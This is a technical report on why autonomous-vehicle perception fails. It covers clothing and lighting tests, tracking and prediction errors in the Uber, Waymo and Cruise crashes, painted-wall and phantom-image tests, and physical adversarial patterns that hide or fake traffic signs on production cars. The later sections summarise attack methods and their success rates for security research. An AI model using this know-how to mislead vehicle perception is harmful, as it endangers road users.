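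None of these studies isolates skin colour, because the people in the two groups also differ in clothing, distance and surroundings. Computer-generated people allow a cleaner test. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) uses 8,400 videos, one for each combination of seven skin colours, 20 actions, ten versions of each action, two camera positions and three backgrounds. Researchers can therefore compare videos that differ only in skin colour. The videos test whether a model recognises what a person is doing, but the same design would work for pedestrian detection.

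### Reflective clothing at night

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested on real cars whether bright clothing helps detectors notice people in poor light and low contrast. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models, at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The driver did not intervene, so only the automatic emergency braking could prevent a collision.

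The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- black clothes
- black clothes with a reflective running jacket
- black clothes with reflective strips, 3 centimetres wide, on the limbs and major joints
- white clothes

The jacket and strips were retroreflective, so they sent light from the headlights back towards the car. Light towers set the lighting at the crosswalk to 0, 10 or 20 lux; US guidance recommends 20. The dummy crossed from either side of the road. Clothing, lighting and crossing direction made 24 combinations with low beams, and the researchers added two with high beams, black clothes and no street lighting. They ran each combination up to three times, stopping early if a car clearly responded or clearly did not.

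The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in 2% of 53. The table shows the average reduction in speed with low beams.

| Outfit | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | none at 0 lux, some at 10 and 20 | 30%, 31% and 84% at 0, 10 and 20 lux | 100% |
| Black with reflective jacket | none | 53%, 58% and 62% at 0, 10 and 20 lux | 100% |
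| Black with reflective strips | none | none | 100% in all runs but one |
| White | none at 0 lux, over 40% at 10 and 20 | about 34%, little affected by lighting | 100% |

According to Carrier Management (2025), the Subaru collided only once, with the strips at 10 lux, after slowing by more than 80%. High beams helped the other two cars. With the dummy in black and no street lighting, the Honda slowed by 40% and the Mazda by 68%.

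The collision rates alone make the Honda and the Mazda look more similar than they were, because any contact counts as a collision. A car that slows by 84% from 40 km/h hits at about 6 km/h, which is far less dangerous than hitting at full speed. The rates also depend on the mix of outfits and lighting, so they cannot be used to predict how often these cars would hit people on the road.

### Why the strips may have hidden the dummy

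On a lit road, the Honda slowed for the dummy in black but not for the same dummy with strips added. The Mazda did the same at every lighting level. The dummy's size, movement and path were unchanged, so the strips almost certainly caused the difference, though how they did so is not yet known.

Drivers recognise a person from the way strips on the joints move together. A detector that processes one frame at a time cannot use that movement. Each frame may show a few bright bars on a dark background, which Kidd and Spivey describe as "a segmented form rather than a complete human form". This explanation fits the Mazda, which slowed for the jacket, a single bright area, but not for the strips. It fits the Honda less well, because the Honda slowed for neither.

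Overexposure is another possible cause, because strong reflections can hide detail as bright lamps do. That would affect both the jacket and the strips, as happened with the Honda.

Kidd and Spivey measured the cars' speed and position but had no access to the detectors' output, so the test could not show whether the software missed the dummy, mislabelled it, or detected it and still did not brake. All three cars had cameras and two also had radar, but the paper does not name those two, so the results cannot show whether radar helped.

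The usual safety tests may also have contributed. AutoInformed's *High Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* reports that the dummies in the IIHS's standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating at night, and the Subaru had earned the top rating, "superior". Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design systems too narrowly, and suggest testing with more kinds of clothing.

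Three models are enough to show that the problem exists in cars on sale and that at least one system largely avoids it, but too few to show how common the problem is.

Road workers usually wear reflective strips on fluorescent clothing, which might keep the human outline intact. The American Automobile Association tested such an outfit on four other cars for AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), again at 40 km/h, with five runs in each condition. At night, without street lighting, the results depended on the car:

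- The Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in every run, whatever it wore.
- The Chevrolet Malibu avoided it once in ordinary clothes and three times in high-visibility clothes.
- The Tesla Model 3 went from four runs to five.
- The Honda Accord went from two runs to none, and gave no warning and did not brake in any of the five high-visibility runs.

In total, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs when it wore ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 when it wore high-visibility clothes, but these totals obscure the Accord's failure. Each car had only five runs per condition. The Accord braked in three of its ten night runs, all with ordinary clothes, and chance alone would produce that split about one time in twelve. The CR-V's similar failure makes chance a less likely explanation, though AAA did not establish whether the two Hondas failed for the same reason.

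By day, the high-visibility outfit did not worsen the performance of any of the four cars. The Model 3 braked automatically in all five runs with the outfit but in none of the runs with ordinary clothes, two of which ended in collisions at about 26 km/h.

### Changing the look of a whole street

In *The Constant Eye*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the appearance of whole scenes, rather than of one object as in clothing tests, and measured the effect on the car's planned path. For their benchmark, navdream, an image generator called Flux repaints real camera images from 2,304 driving scenes, each in ten styles, including heavy snow, sunset, dappled light, a faded photograph and a toy-like video game. Flux is instructed to leave the road and every object in place, so that the human driver's original path remains a good one.

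Wang and colleagues tested three end-to-end planners that choose a path in different ways. LTF calculates one path directly, DiffusionDrive starts from rough paths and refines them in steps, and GTRS-Dense scores a large set of ready-made paths and picks the best. The benchmark's score, from 0 to 100, combines progress and comfort with penalties for collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and ignoring traffic lights. Because the penalties are multipliers, one serious error can reduce a scene's score to zero.

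The team tried two remedies. The first was to add five of the repainted styles to the training data, keeping the other five for testing. The second was to replace the planner's image-processing part with DINOv3, a vision foundation model, which is a large network trained on a very broad collection of images. The team kept DINOv3 frozen, or unchanged, during training on driving data and trained only the parts that turn its output into a path. The table shows how much of its score each planner lost on the five styles that no version had trained on.

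| Planner | Original version | Extra training on other styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

The original planners' losses averaged 6 to 10%, so the paper's description of them as a collapse is too strong. But some individual failures were severe, such as a snow scene in which LTF's planned path left the road and hit the kerb. In a separate, larger test on ordinary images, frozen DINOv3 also slightly improved all three planners.

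The navdream benchmark has several weaknesses. Wang and colleagues do not measure how well Flux preserved the scenes, and an image generator could blur or remove a distant pedestrian. Heavy snow also hides things and makes roads slippery, so the path a person drove on a clear day may no longer be the best one. The test is open-loop, meaning the planner's choices do not affect the images it receives next, so the test cannot show whether a small error would grow or correct itself. And because navdream changes the appearance of the whole scene at once, it does not test how a planner handles one strangely dressed person on an ordinary street.

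Another experiment helps explain why the remedy works. It compared two copies of a smaller version of DINOv3 in LTF, one frozen and one trained further on driving data. Both scored 86.4 on the original scenes, but on the repainted ones the frozen copy fell to 84.5 and the other to 79.9. The extra training had probably taught the network surface details that were useful only in the original images, much like the red of the fire engines. On the larger test of ordinary scenes, this training raised the score only from 86.4 to 86.8.

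## Unusual movement

A single image does not show an object's velocity, so the tracker estimates it from the object's positions over time. Unusual movement can cause errors at several steps in this process, even when the detector's bounding boxes are correct.

### How a tracker turns boxes into a velocity

For every new frame, a typical tracker does the following:

1. It calculates where each object on its list should be by now.
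2. It compares these expected positions with the detector's new boxes and pairs the ones that fit best.
3. It corrects each object's position and velocity using the paired box.
4. It adds the result to the object's history, which it passes to the prediction stage.

A drone that follows one chosen person does much the same for a single target.

The usual tool for the first and third steps is a Kalman filter, according to *GenTrack* (2025). This is a method that combines a forecast based on earlier measurements with the newest measurement. The common version assumes constant velocity, so with a time *t* between frames:

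expected position = old position + old velocity × *t*

The difference between the measured and the expected position is the gap. The tracker uses it to correct both estimates:

new position = expected position + *a* × gap

new velocity = old velocity + *b* × gap / *t*

The weights *a* and *b* set how much each new measurement counts. A full Kalman filter recalculates them in each frame, but fixed values are enough to show the effect. High weights make the tracker respond quickly but let the detector's jitter through, while low weights give smooth estimates that lag behind.

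Suppose a tracker running ten times a second, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, has correctly measured a person walking to the right at 1.5 metres per second. The person then turns round and walks back at the same speed. In the next frame, the tracker's predicted position is 15 centimetres to the right of the turning point, but the person is 15 centimetres to the left of it. This 30-centimetre error only lowers the velocity estimate to 0.9 metres per second to the right. The estimate is close to zero after two frames and takes five frames, or half a second, to approach 1.5 metres per second to the left. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 6.7 metres in that time.

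*Distributed Kalman–Consensus Filtering with Adaptive Uncertainty Weighting for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) tested a constant-velocity filter on mobile robots with lidar. The filter followed most objects well while they moved in straight lines, but its position error spiked briefly when they reversed direction.

The survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) notes that constant-velocity trackers are among the best on MOTChallenge, a widely used set of test videos in which most movement is linear, but do worse on datasets with irregular movement. A high MOTChallenge score is therefore weak evidence about how a tracker will handle a child playing at the roadside.

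### When matching fails

A lagging velocity estimate corrects itself within a few frames, but a tracker that fails to pair a box with the right object can lose that object's whole history.

Many trackers measure how well a new box fits the predicted one by their overlap, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the person walking at 1.5 metres per second has a box half a metre wide, and stops dead while the detector misses them for three frames. When the detector finds the person again in the fourth frame, the predicted box is 60 centimetres further on. The two boxes no longer overlap, so the tracker may treat the person as a new object with a new identity number.

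A change of shape can have the same effect. A standing person might fill a box 0.5 metres wide and 1.8 metres high, while someone lying down might fill a box with those dimensions swapped. The two boxes overlap by 16% at most. If the tracker requires 30%, it will also treat a person who falls during a few lost frames as a new object. If no frames were lost, it would probably keep track of the person, because each box during the fall would overlap enough with the one before it.

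The new object starts with a single position and no measured movement. If each position measurement is typically off by 10 centimetres, the velocity calculated from two frames a tenth of a second apart is typically off by 1.4 metres per second, about walking speed. With measurements 0.9 seconds apart, the error falls to 0.16 metres per second. Losing an object's history can therefore leave the car without a useful velocity estimate for that object for most of a second.

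Newer trackers use more than expected position. BoT-SORT also compares objects' appearance and corrects for the camera's motion, and OC-SORT uses the direction an object has been moving. The survey recommends OC-SORT for irregular movement. Neither tracker can restore an object's history if another part of the software deliberately discards it, as happened in Tempe, Arizona.

### Tempe, 2018: a new label erased the history

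On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car, a converted Volvo XC90, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, with a human operator at the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, published what the software had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
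|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
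| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

Radar first detected the woman more than five seconds before the collision, and the later labels came from lidar. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and whenever its label for her changed, it ignored all her earlier positions when predicting her path.

A person crossing the road at 1.5 metres per second is 3.9 metres from the point of collision 2.6 seconds before impact. With one second of history, a predictor measures 1.5 metres of movement, extends it for 2.6 seconds and gets a path that meets the car's. With only the latest position, it has no movement to extend, so it places the person 3.9 metres to the side for the whole period. If the label changes again one second later, the person is 2.4 metres away and the predictor again has no history. It therefore treats a person walking steadily across the road as a series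 of stationary objects, each closer to the car's path.

Besides the resets, another problem was that Uber's software gave each object a likely goal based on its label. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. So whenever a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would move along the left lane rather than across it. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

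Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could use their measured velocity to predict a crossing, but only if it continuously labelled them as pedestrians.

The reset at 2.6 seconds came when the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 44.6 miles per hour (72 km/h). The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but a limit on jerk meant that it needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. Stopping within those limits takes about 42 metres at that speed, so a correct prediction would have left just enough room to stop.

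The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

The crash also involved failures other than prediction. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

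Crossing away from a crosswalk is not rare. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had encountered people crossing this way. A movement can therefore be common on the road but unusual for the software if its designers didn't account for it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version labelled the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and stopped in time. Uber's simulation tested several changes at once, and the new version also got the label right,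 so the result does not show how much keeping the earlier positions alone would have helped.

### Phoenix, 2023: a pickup towed backwards

A tracker can follow an object for a long time without interruption and still give a misleading estimate of where it is going. Cars and trucks normally travel in the direction they point, so the angle of the bounding box helps predict a turn before the vehicle has moved far. This rule fails for a vehicle on a tow truck and for a wheelchair user who pushes backwards with their feet.

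On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the center turn lane, but part of the pickup stuck out into the Waymo's lane, and the front left of the Waymo touched it. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the contacts to an incorrect prediction of the towed pickup's motion. The pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following directly behind it. The report does not give the path the software predicted, and it leaves the field for the cause blank.

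One possible explanation is that the software predicted the pickup's path from the angle of its body. If a vehicle moves at 10 metres per second with its body turned 20 degrees from its direction of travel, this method gives it a sideways speed of 3.4 metres per second. Within about a second, the pickup's predicted position would have shifted by nearly a lane's width, and a planner could treat the space ahead as free while the pickup was still in it. The pickup also faced the approaching Waymo, so its body pointed roughly opposite to its measured velocity.

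Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare, which is plausible for the fleet as a whole. But once one car has misjudged the pickup, other Waymo cars nearby are likely to make the same mistake because they run the same software. Two human drivers would have been less likely to fail in the same way minutes apart.

The company updated the software in all its cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. The recall, which covered 444 driving systems, followed in February. The report does not explain how the new software predicts the motion of towed vehicles.

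### San Francisco, 2023: a bus with a hidden front

An articulated bus has two sections connected by a flexible joint, so one box with one heading describes it badly when it turns. Software from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, represented the two sections separately and predicted that the rear would follow the front, as it normally does.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes a collision on 23 March 2023 between a driverless Cruise car and an articulated bus. The bus pulled out from a stop in front of the car, which at first detected both sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section completely hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would go with it, so the car braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

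The car's sensors still had the rear section in view. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front section instead of the actual movement of the rear. The collision, at about 10 miles per hour (16 km/h), damaged the car's front fender and injured nobody.

Such an error can matter within a few seconds. If a bus moving at 8 metres per second brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 12 metres in the next two seconds. A prediction based on constant speed would be 16 metres, leaving the car 4 metres less room than planned. After three seconds the error is 9 metres.

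Cruise had introduced the faulty behaviour in a software release on 12 January 2023. It updated all its vehicles on 25 March, two days after the crash, and the recall covered 300 systems. The company reported no other collision from this cause in over a million driverless miles, and its tests indicated that the error would not recur. It did not publish how it had changed the prediction.

Uber's software discarded earlier observations too readily, whereas Cruise's gave too much weight to an estimate that it could no longer check. Software is often right to keep tracking hidden objects, because a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van may come out on the other side. It is difficult to decide how quickly the software should drop an old estimate when a visible part of the same object starts to move differently.

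### Kangaroos and the distance error

Some animals move in ways that disrupt the measurement of their position. In 2015, Volvo engineers went to Australia to film kangaroos for an animal detection system they had developed for moose and other large, slower animals. According to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017), Volvo Australia's technical manager, David Pickett, said that a kangaroo looked further away to the system in mid-air and closer when it landed.

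The trade magazine ITS International explains that the system used the ground as a reference for distance. On flat ground, the lower an object's feet appear in the image, the closer it is. This works only while the feet touch the ground. Otherwise:

apparent distance = true distance × camera height / (camera height − height of feet)

If a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and a kangaroo 40 metres away has its feet 0.4 metres off the ground, the kangaroo appears to be 56 metres away. It takes about 0.3 seconds to rise that far, so it seems to recede at more than 50 metres per second, then rush back as it lands. A tracker would calculate implausible velocities if it accepted these measurements and could lose the animal if it rejected them.

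Volvo was combining the camera with radar, which measures distance directly and should reduce this error. Even so, the company told Australia's ABC News in 2017 that after 18 months of study it had no reliable way to detect kangaroos. That statement is too old to describe cars on sale in 2026, but the geometric problem still applies to any system that estimates distance from where an object seems to meet the ground.

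### Have learned predictors solved the problem?

Many modern predictors are neural networks that learn likely paths from recorded traffic, so they do not need a hand-written rule that bicycles stay in their lane. They usually predict several possible paths for each object and assign each path a probability. This removes some of the rigid assumptions that failed in Tempe, but recent tests show that learned predictors still depend heavily on the tracker.

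Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiMAP* that nearly all prediction methods assume reliable tracks. But most published trackers score below 72% on IDF1, a measure of how consistently a tracker gives the same object the same identity. Their method stores the detections from each past frame on a map of the lanes, then works backwards through these maps from an object's current state to reconstruct its past path without using identity numbers.

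In tests without tracking on Argoverse 2, a large collection of recorded traffic, HiMAP's predictions were more accurate than those of QCNet, an established learned predictor retrained for this condition. The error at the end of the predicted path was 11% lower, the average error along the path was 12% lower, and the share of cases in which every predicted path missed was 4% lower. In Tempe, the woman would have left a trail of detections that such a method could use even as the system kept assigning her new identities. But the object's label is one of HiMAP's inputs, so changing labels might still disturb the reconstruction. The reported gains are also averages over ordinary traffic and don't measure performance on people who move erratically.

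Prediction remains uncertain even with perfect tracks. On the same benchmark, the best of six paths predicted by MTR, a learned predictor, ends 1.44 metres from the true position, while its most likely path ends 4.39 metres away, more than the width of a typical lane. The lower figure is useful for comparing models, but a car on the road has to act before the best path can be identified.

Another approach is to train the predictor on faulty tracks. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) adds artificial errors to pedestrians' histories during training. The errors drift over time, as a real tracker's do, and the predictor also receives an estimate of how uncertain each position is. This should help with a box that wobbles, but the method explicitly excludes missing observations and recovery after the tracker has switched identities.

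An object's movement history can also have gaps when nothing moves strangely. Software that handles ten lidar scans a second has 100 milliseconds for each, and it drops any scan that takes longer. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) altered lidar data to make the detectors in Autoware and Apollo, another widely used driving system, output more objects. Average processing time rose by up to 11.5 milliseconds, which raised the percentage of dropped frames by 9%. The paths predicted by Trajectron++, a learned predictor, then deviated significantly. A crowded street could therefore leave gaps in the history a car uses to predict an erratic pedestrian's path.

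*AMD* (2025) notes that abrupt manoeuvres and erratic road users are scarce in prediction datasets. They therefore have little effect on average scores, so some researchers test rare movements separately. *SAIL* (2026) builds one test set from the 1 to 5% of cases with the largest prediction errors and another from those with the highest risk of collision. It also groups cases by behaviour: sudden acceleration, sudden braking, abrupt lane changes and sharp turns. The behaviour groups are the most useful for finding the cause of an error, because a large error alone does not show what was unusual about the movement. But they are mostly car manoeuvres and do not cover a person crawling or a dog doubling back.

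A benchmark built for chaotic traffic can still leave out the cases in which tracking fails. *MotoVerse* (2026), recorded from motorcycles and scooters in dense, unstructured traffic, tests how well a model predicts 1.5 seconds of an object's movement from the preceding half second. Its 10,133 test samples come only from unbroken tracks of at least 61 frames. Road users that a tracker would keep losing therefore appear only with complete histories, if they appear at all. The benchmark covers motorised two-wheelers, cars, buses and trucks, so it provides no results for pedestrians, wheelchair users or animals.

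An electric scooter rider has the outline of a standing person but moves at a speed closer to a bicycle's. *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that traditional test scenarios include these riders only occasionally, and that most of the few datasets containing them cover detection or the rider's intentions, not how a car responds. It presents a simulator that reconstructs encounters from real driving data and then varies the rider's movement. Such a closed-loop test could show whether a late or wrong prediction leads to a collision, which can't be determined from the prediction error in metres alone.

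## Misleading pictures, signs and written words

A vehicle can respond wrongly to something its detector has recognised correctly. For example, it may treat a photograph of a cyclist as a person on the road, or a traffic light carried on a truck as a signal that drivers must obey.

### Why a picture can pass for the real thing

A camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled. An object's height in the image depends on both its true height and its distance:

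height in the image = focal length × true height / distance

A cyclist 1.8 metres tall seen from 20 metres away fills as many pixels as a half-size photograph of the same cyclist seen from 10 metres. To tell them apart in a single frame, a network needs other clues, such as the edge of the photograph. It learns to use those clues only if they help during training, and they rarely help in ordinary driving data because nearly everything that looks like a cyclist is one.

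Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, blame detectors that have never learned to distinguish real objects from fake ones. They do not consider this a software bug, because no single line of code would fix it. *PHANTOM* (2025) found that the wheels and rear edges of an illusory car influenced a detector most, and a flat picture can show these as well as a real car can.

Networks that estimate distance from one image make a similar mistake. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements that create an illusion of depth. All six networks they tested predicted solid shapes on flat surfaces. In one example, a network correctly predicted that a painted road was flat when given the whole street, but predicted obstacles when given only the painted part.

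The researchers measured the error by adding up how sharply the estimated surface bends, a total that should be close to zero on a flat road. In a control test, a scene with an illusion scored about 861, and the same scene with the illusion edited out scored about 54. These were general-purpose networks, so the scores do not measure the performance of any particular car.

Ordinary patterns on the road can also be misleading. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) includes tests with tyre marks, shadows and road repairs that resemble lane markings.

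### Cyclists on a van, lights on a truck and the moon

Cognata, which makes driving simulators, found that image-recognition software mistook cyclists printed on the back of a van for real ones. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded* presents this as an error in the software's output and does not describe any vehicle reacting to it.

A van with a picture of cyclists on it is a real obstacle, so slowing down for it may be correct. The greater risk is that a self-driving car might predict that the "cyclists" will move at 20 km/h when the van is driving at 50 km/h. A distance sensor would confirm that something solid is there, but not that the cyclists are only a picture.

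In June 2021, the owner of a Tesla Model 3 posted a video of the car driving on Autopilot on a motorway at over 80 miles per hour (129 km/h). On the car's display, traffic lights seemed to stream out of the truck ahead, but the car did not brake for them. A second video showed that the truck was carrying unlit traffic lights, according to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*

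The display suggests that the software assumed traffic lights stand still. It would then have added each new detection as another light fixed to the road, which the car passed a moment later. The video alone cannot confirm this.

The following month, another owner posted a video of a Tesla that repeatedly mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* reproduces the post, in which the owner wrote that the car "wanted to keep slowing down". The moon was low and unusually yellow. It spans about half a degree of the view, the same as a 30-centimetre traffic-light lens at 33 metres. A car travelling at 30 metres per second would pass that lens in just over a second, and the lens would look larger as the car approached, whereas the moon stays the same size. Software that compares frames could therefore rule the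 moon out.

*Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (Levin) describes similar videos. One Tesla kept stopping at the same spot on a road because of a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, and another began to slow for a Burger King sign. Tesla's feature for traffic lights and stop signs was still in beta, and owners had to switch it on.

The evidence for all these Tesla cases is video from owners, without data from the cars. The AI Incident Database lists the moon and truck cases, but its entries rely on the same posts and on press articles. The videos are reasonable evidence that the errors happened with the software of that time, but they cannot show how common the errors were or whether Tesla's 2026 software still makes them.

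### A wall painted as a road

In March 2025, the engineer and YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot towards a Styrofoam wall that looked like the road ahead. The car went through it at 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). A Lexus prototype with lidar stopped in front of the wall, according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*.

Some viewers called the test fake. Rober published raw footage and said that Autopilot had switched off 17 frames before the impact, for reasons he did not know, while his feet were off the pedals (NDTV quotes the reply). Even at 24 frames a second, a slow rate for video, 17 frames last only 0.7 seconds, and a car at 40 miles per hour travels 13 metres in that time. Braking from that speed takes about 22 metres on dry asphalt, so it was too late to stop when Autopilot switched off.

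Rober had not used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. Kyle Paul, a Tesla owner, repeated the test with it in two vehicles. Carscoops reports that a 2022 Model Y failed to detect the wall until it was inches away, while a Cybertruck with Tesla's newer computer stopped every time. The vehicles differed in more than one way, so the test can't show which difference mattered. But the Cybertruck's result suggests that a car can detect such a wall without lidar.

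One clue that a scene is painted on a wall is how fast it grows as the car approaches. At 40 miles per hour, a car 30 metres from the wall is 12 metres from it a second later, and everything painted on the wall appears 2.5 times as large. A real car standing 100 metres down the road would appear only 1.2 times as large. A network that uses several frames could learn this difference, although Tesla has not said whether its software does.

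*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) blocked simulated roads with a wall. In four out of five cases, the wall had a full-size picture of a road on it. Four driving models that had scored around 100 on matching routes without the wall all scored 0 with it. In one run, the model SimLingo planned its path along the road in the picture and identified a vehicle there.

The picture cannot be the only cause, because one of the four models, PlanT 2.0, uses no camera images and receives object positions directly from the simulator. Another, TransFuser++, has lidar and still failed to react to the wall. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road instead, PlanT 2.0's score fell by 70% and TransFuser++'s by 27%. These models had probably learned to drive around familiar obstacles but not to stop when there was no way through. Lidar can measure the distance to a wall, but this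 helps only if the driving model has learned to use the measurement.

### Phantom pedestrians and road signs

Several years before the painted-wall videos, Nassi and colleagues used projected images to test a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver. They call a projected or displayed image a phantom if a driver-assistance system treats it as a real object.

On a closed road, the Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian, slowing from 18 to 14 miles per hour (29 to 23 km/h). In another test, an advertisement on a digital billboard showed a stop sign for an eighth of a second, and Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The Mobileye unit gave false notifications for phantom road signs.

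The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a projected person. The researchers think Tesla chose a "better safe than sorry" policy that let the car brake for an object only the camera detected. If the car had braked only when a second sensor also detected the object, it would have ignored the phantom but might also have ignored a real pedestrian whom the radar missed.

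The team proposed a check called GhostBusters, which uses only camera images. Four small networks each examine one property of a detected road sign:

- **Context:** whether a sign makes sense in that place, judged from its surroundings.
- **Surface:** whether the sign has an unlikely texture, such as bricks or leaves.
- **Light:** whether its brightness is unusual for a real sign.
- **Depth:** whether the sign and its surroundings shift between frames as they would in a real three-dimensional scene.

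GhostBusters uses a fifth network to combine the results of four others. In its developers' test, it detected 99.4% of the phantom signs without rejecting any real ones. The test images came from night drives and showed only road signs, so the result does not cover projected pedestrians or screens in daylight.

A very low error rate could still cause problems in a large fleet. If a million cars each pass 100 signs a day and the check wrongly rejects one real sign in 10,000, the fleet ignores 10,000 real signs a day.

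The same four checks would help with only some of the earlier cases. The traffic lights on the truck were solid objects with normal surfaces, so only context could show that they were cargo. These experiments used Tesla hardware and software from 2020 or earlier, so they are not evidence of how a 2026 model would react.

### Altered signs and production cars

An attacker can also put an adversarial pattern on a real sign so that a detector misses it, or print a poster that makes a detector report a sign that is not there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial car's sign reader. A later section covers adversarial patterns on other objects, including an umbrella that misleads drones.

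Most later studies tested only laboratory models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published methods for hiding signs against four production cars. The cars were 2023 or 2024 models from major brands, but the researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to identify them. They presented the work at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2025.

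Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The researchers did not know how the cars' software worked, so they computed the patterns using two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The five pairs, three methods and two detectors gave 30 combinations. They tested each combination in three drives on the roof of a car park, at 5 miles per hour (8 km/h) in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign to the driver when it should have.

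All the cars read the unaltered signs every time, and 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two, both against the stop sign on the same car, worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested patterns on laboratory models other than the ones used to create them.

### Why the cars did better than the laboratory models

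One likely reason is that many cars store the signs they detect. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the hidden sign. They had stored its type and location until they passed that place, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops a lost object within three seconds.

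Laboratory studies usually report the average share of frames in which an attack works. For a car with this kind of memory, a single successful detection can be enough to defeat a hiding attack. Suppose the car has *m* separate chances to detect and remember a sign, and the attack works with probability *p* each time:

chance that the sign stays hidden = *p*^*m*

chance that a false sign appears = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

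With *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but makes a false one appear 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to laboratory measurements of patterns designed with full knowledge of the detector. The three hiding methods worked in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames on average. When the calculation included memory, the estimated success rates fell to 7%, 45% and 5%.

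Memory therefore makes a car less likely to miss a real sign but more likely to keep a false one. It could let a phantom sign affect a car after the image disappears, although the 2020 experiments did not test this explanation.

Memory cannot explain all the results. The one car without memory resisted all six patterns, while the car that missed altered stop signs had memory. That car may have used a detector unusually similar to the public ones, but the researchers could not inspect its software. Maps do not explain the results either, because no map would have included temporary signs on a car park roof.

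The low speed may also have helped the cars. A car 50 metres away takes 22 seconds to reach the sign at 5 miles per hour, but only about 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. If the car has one chance each second to remember the sign, and a pattern hides the sign 80% of the time, the car misses it entirely in 0.7% of slow approaches and 41% of faster ones. These figures assume that the chances are independent, but whatever hides a sign in one second often hides it in the next. Even so, the slow test could understate the risk at normal speeds.

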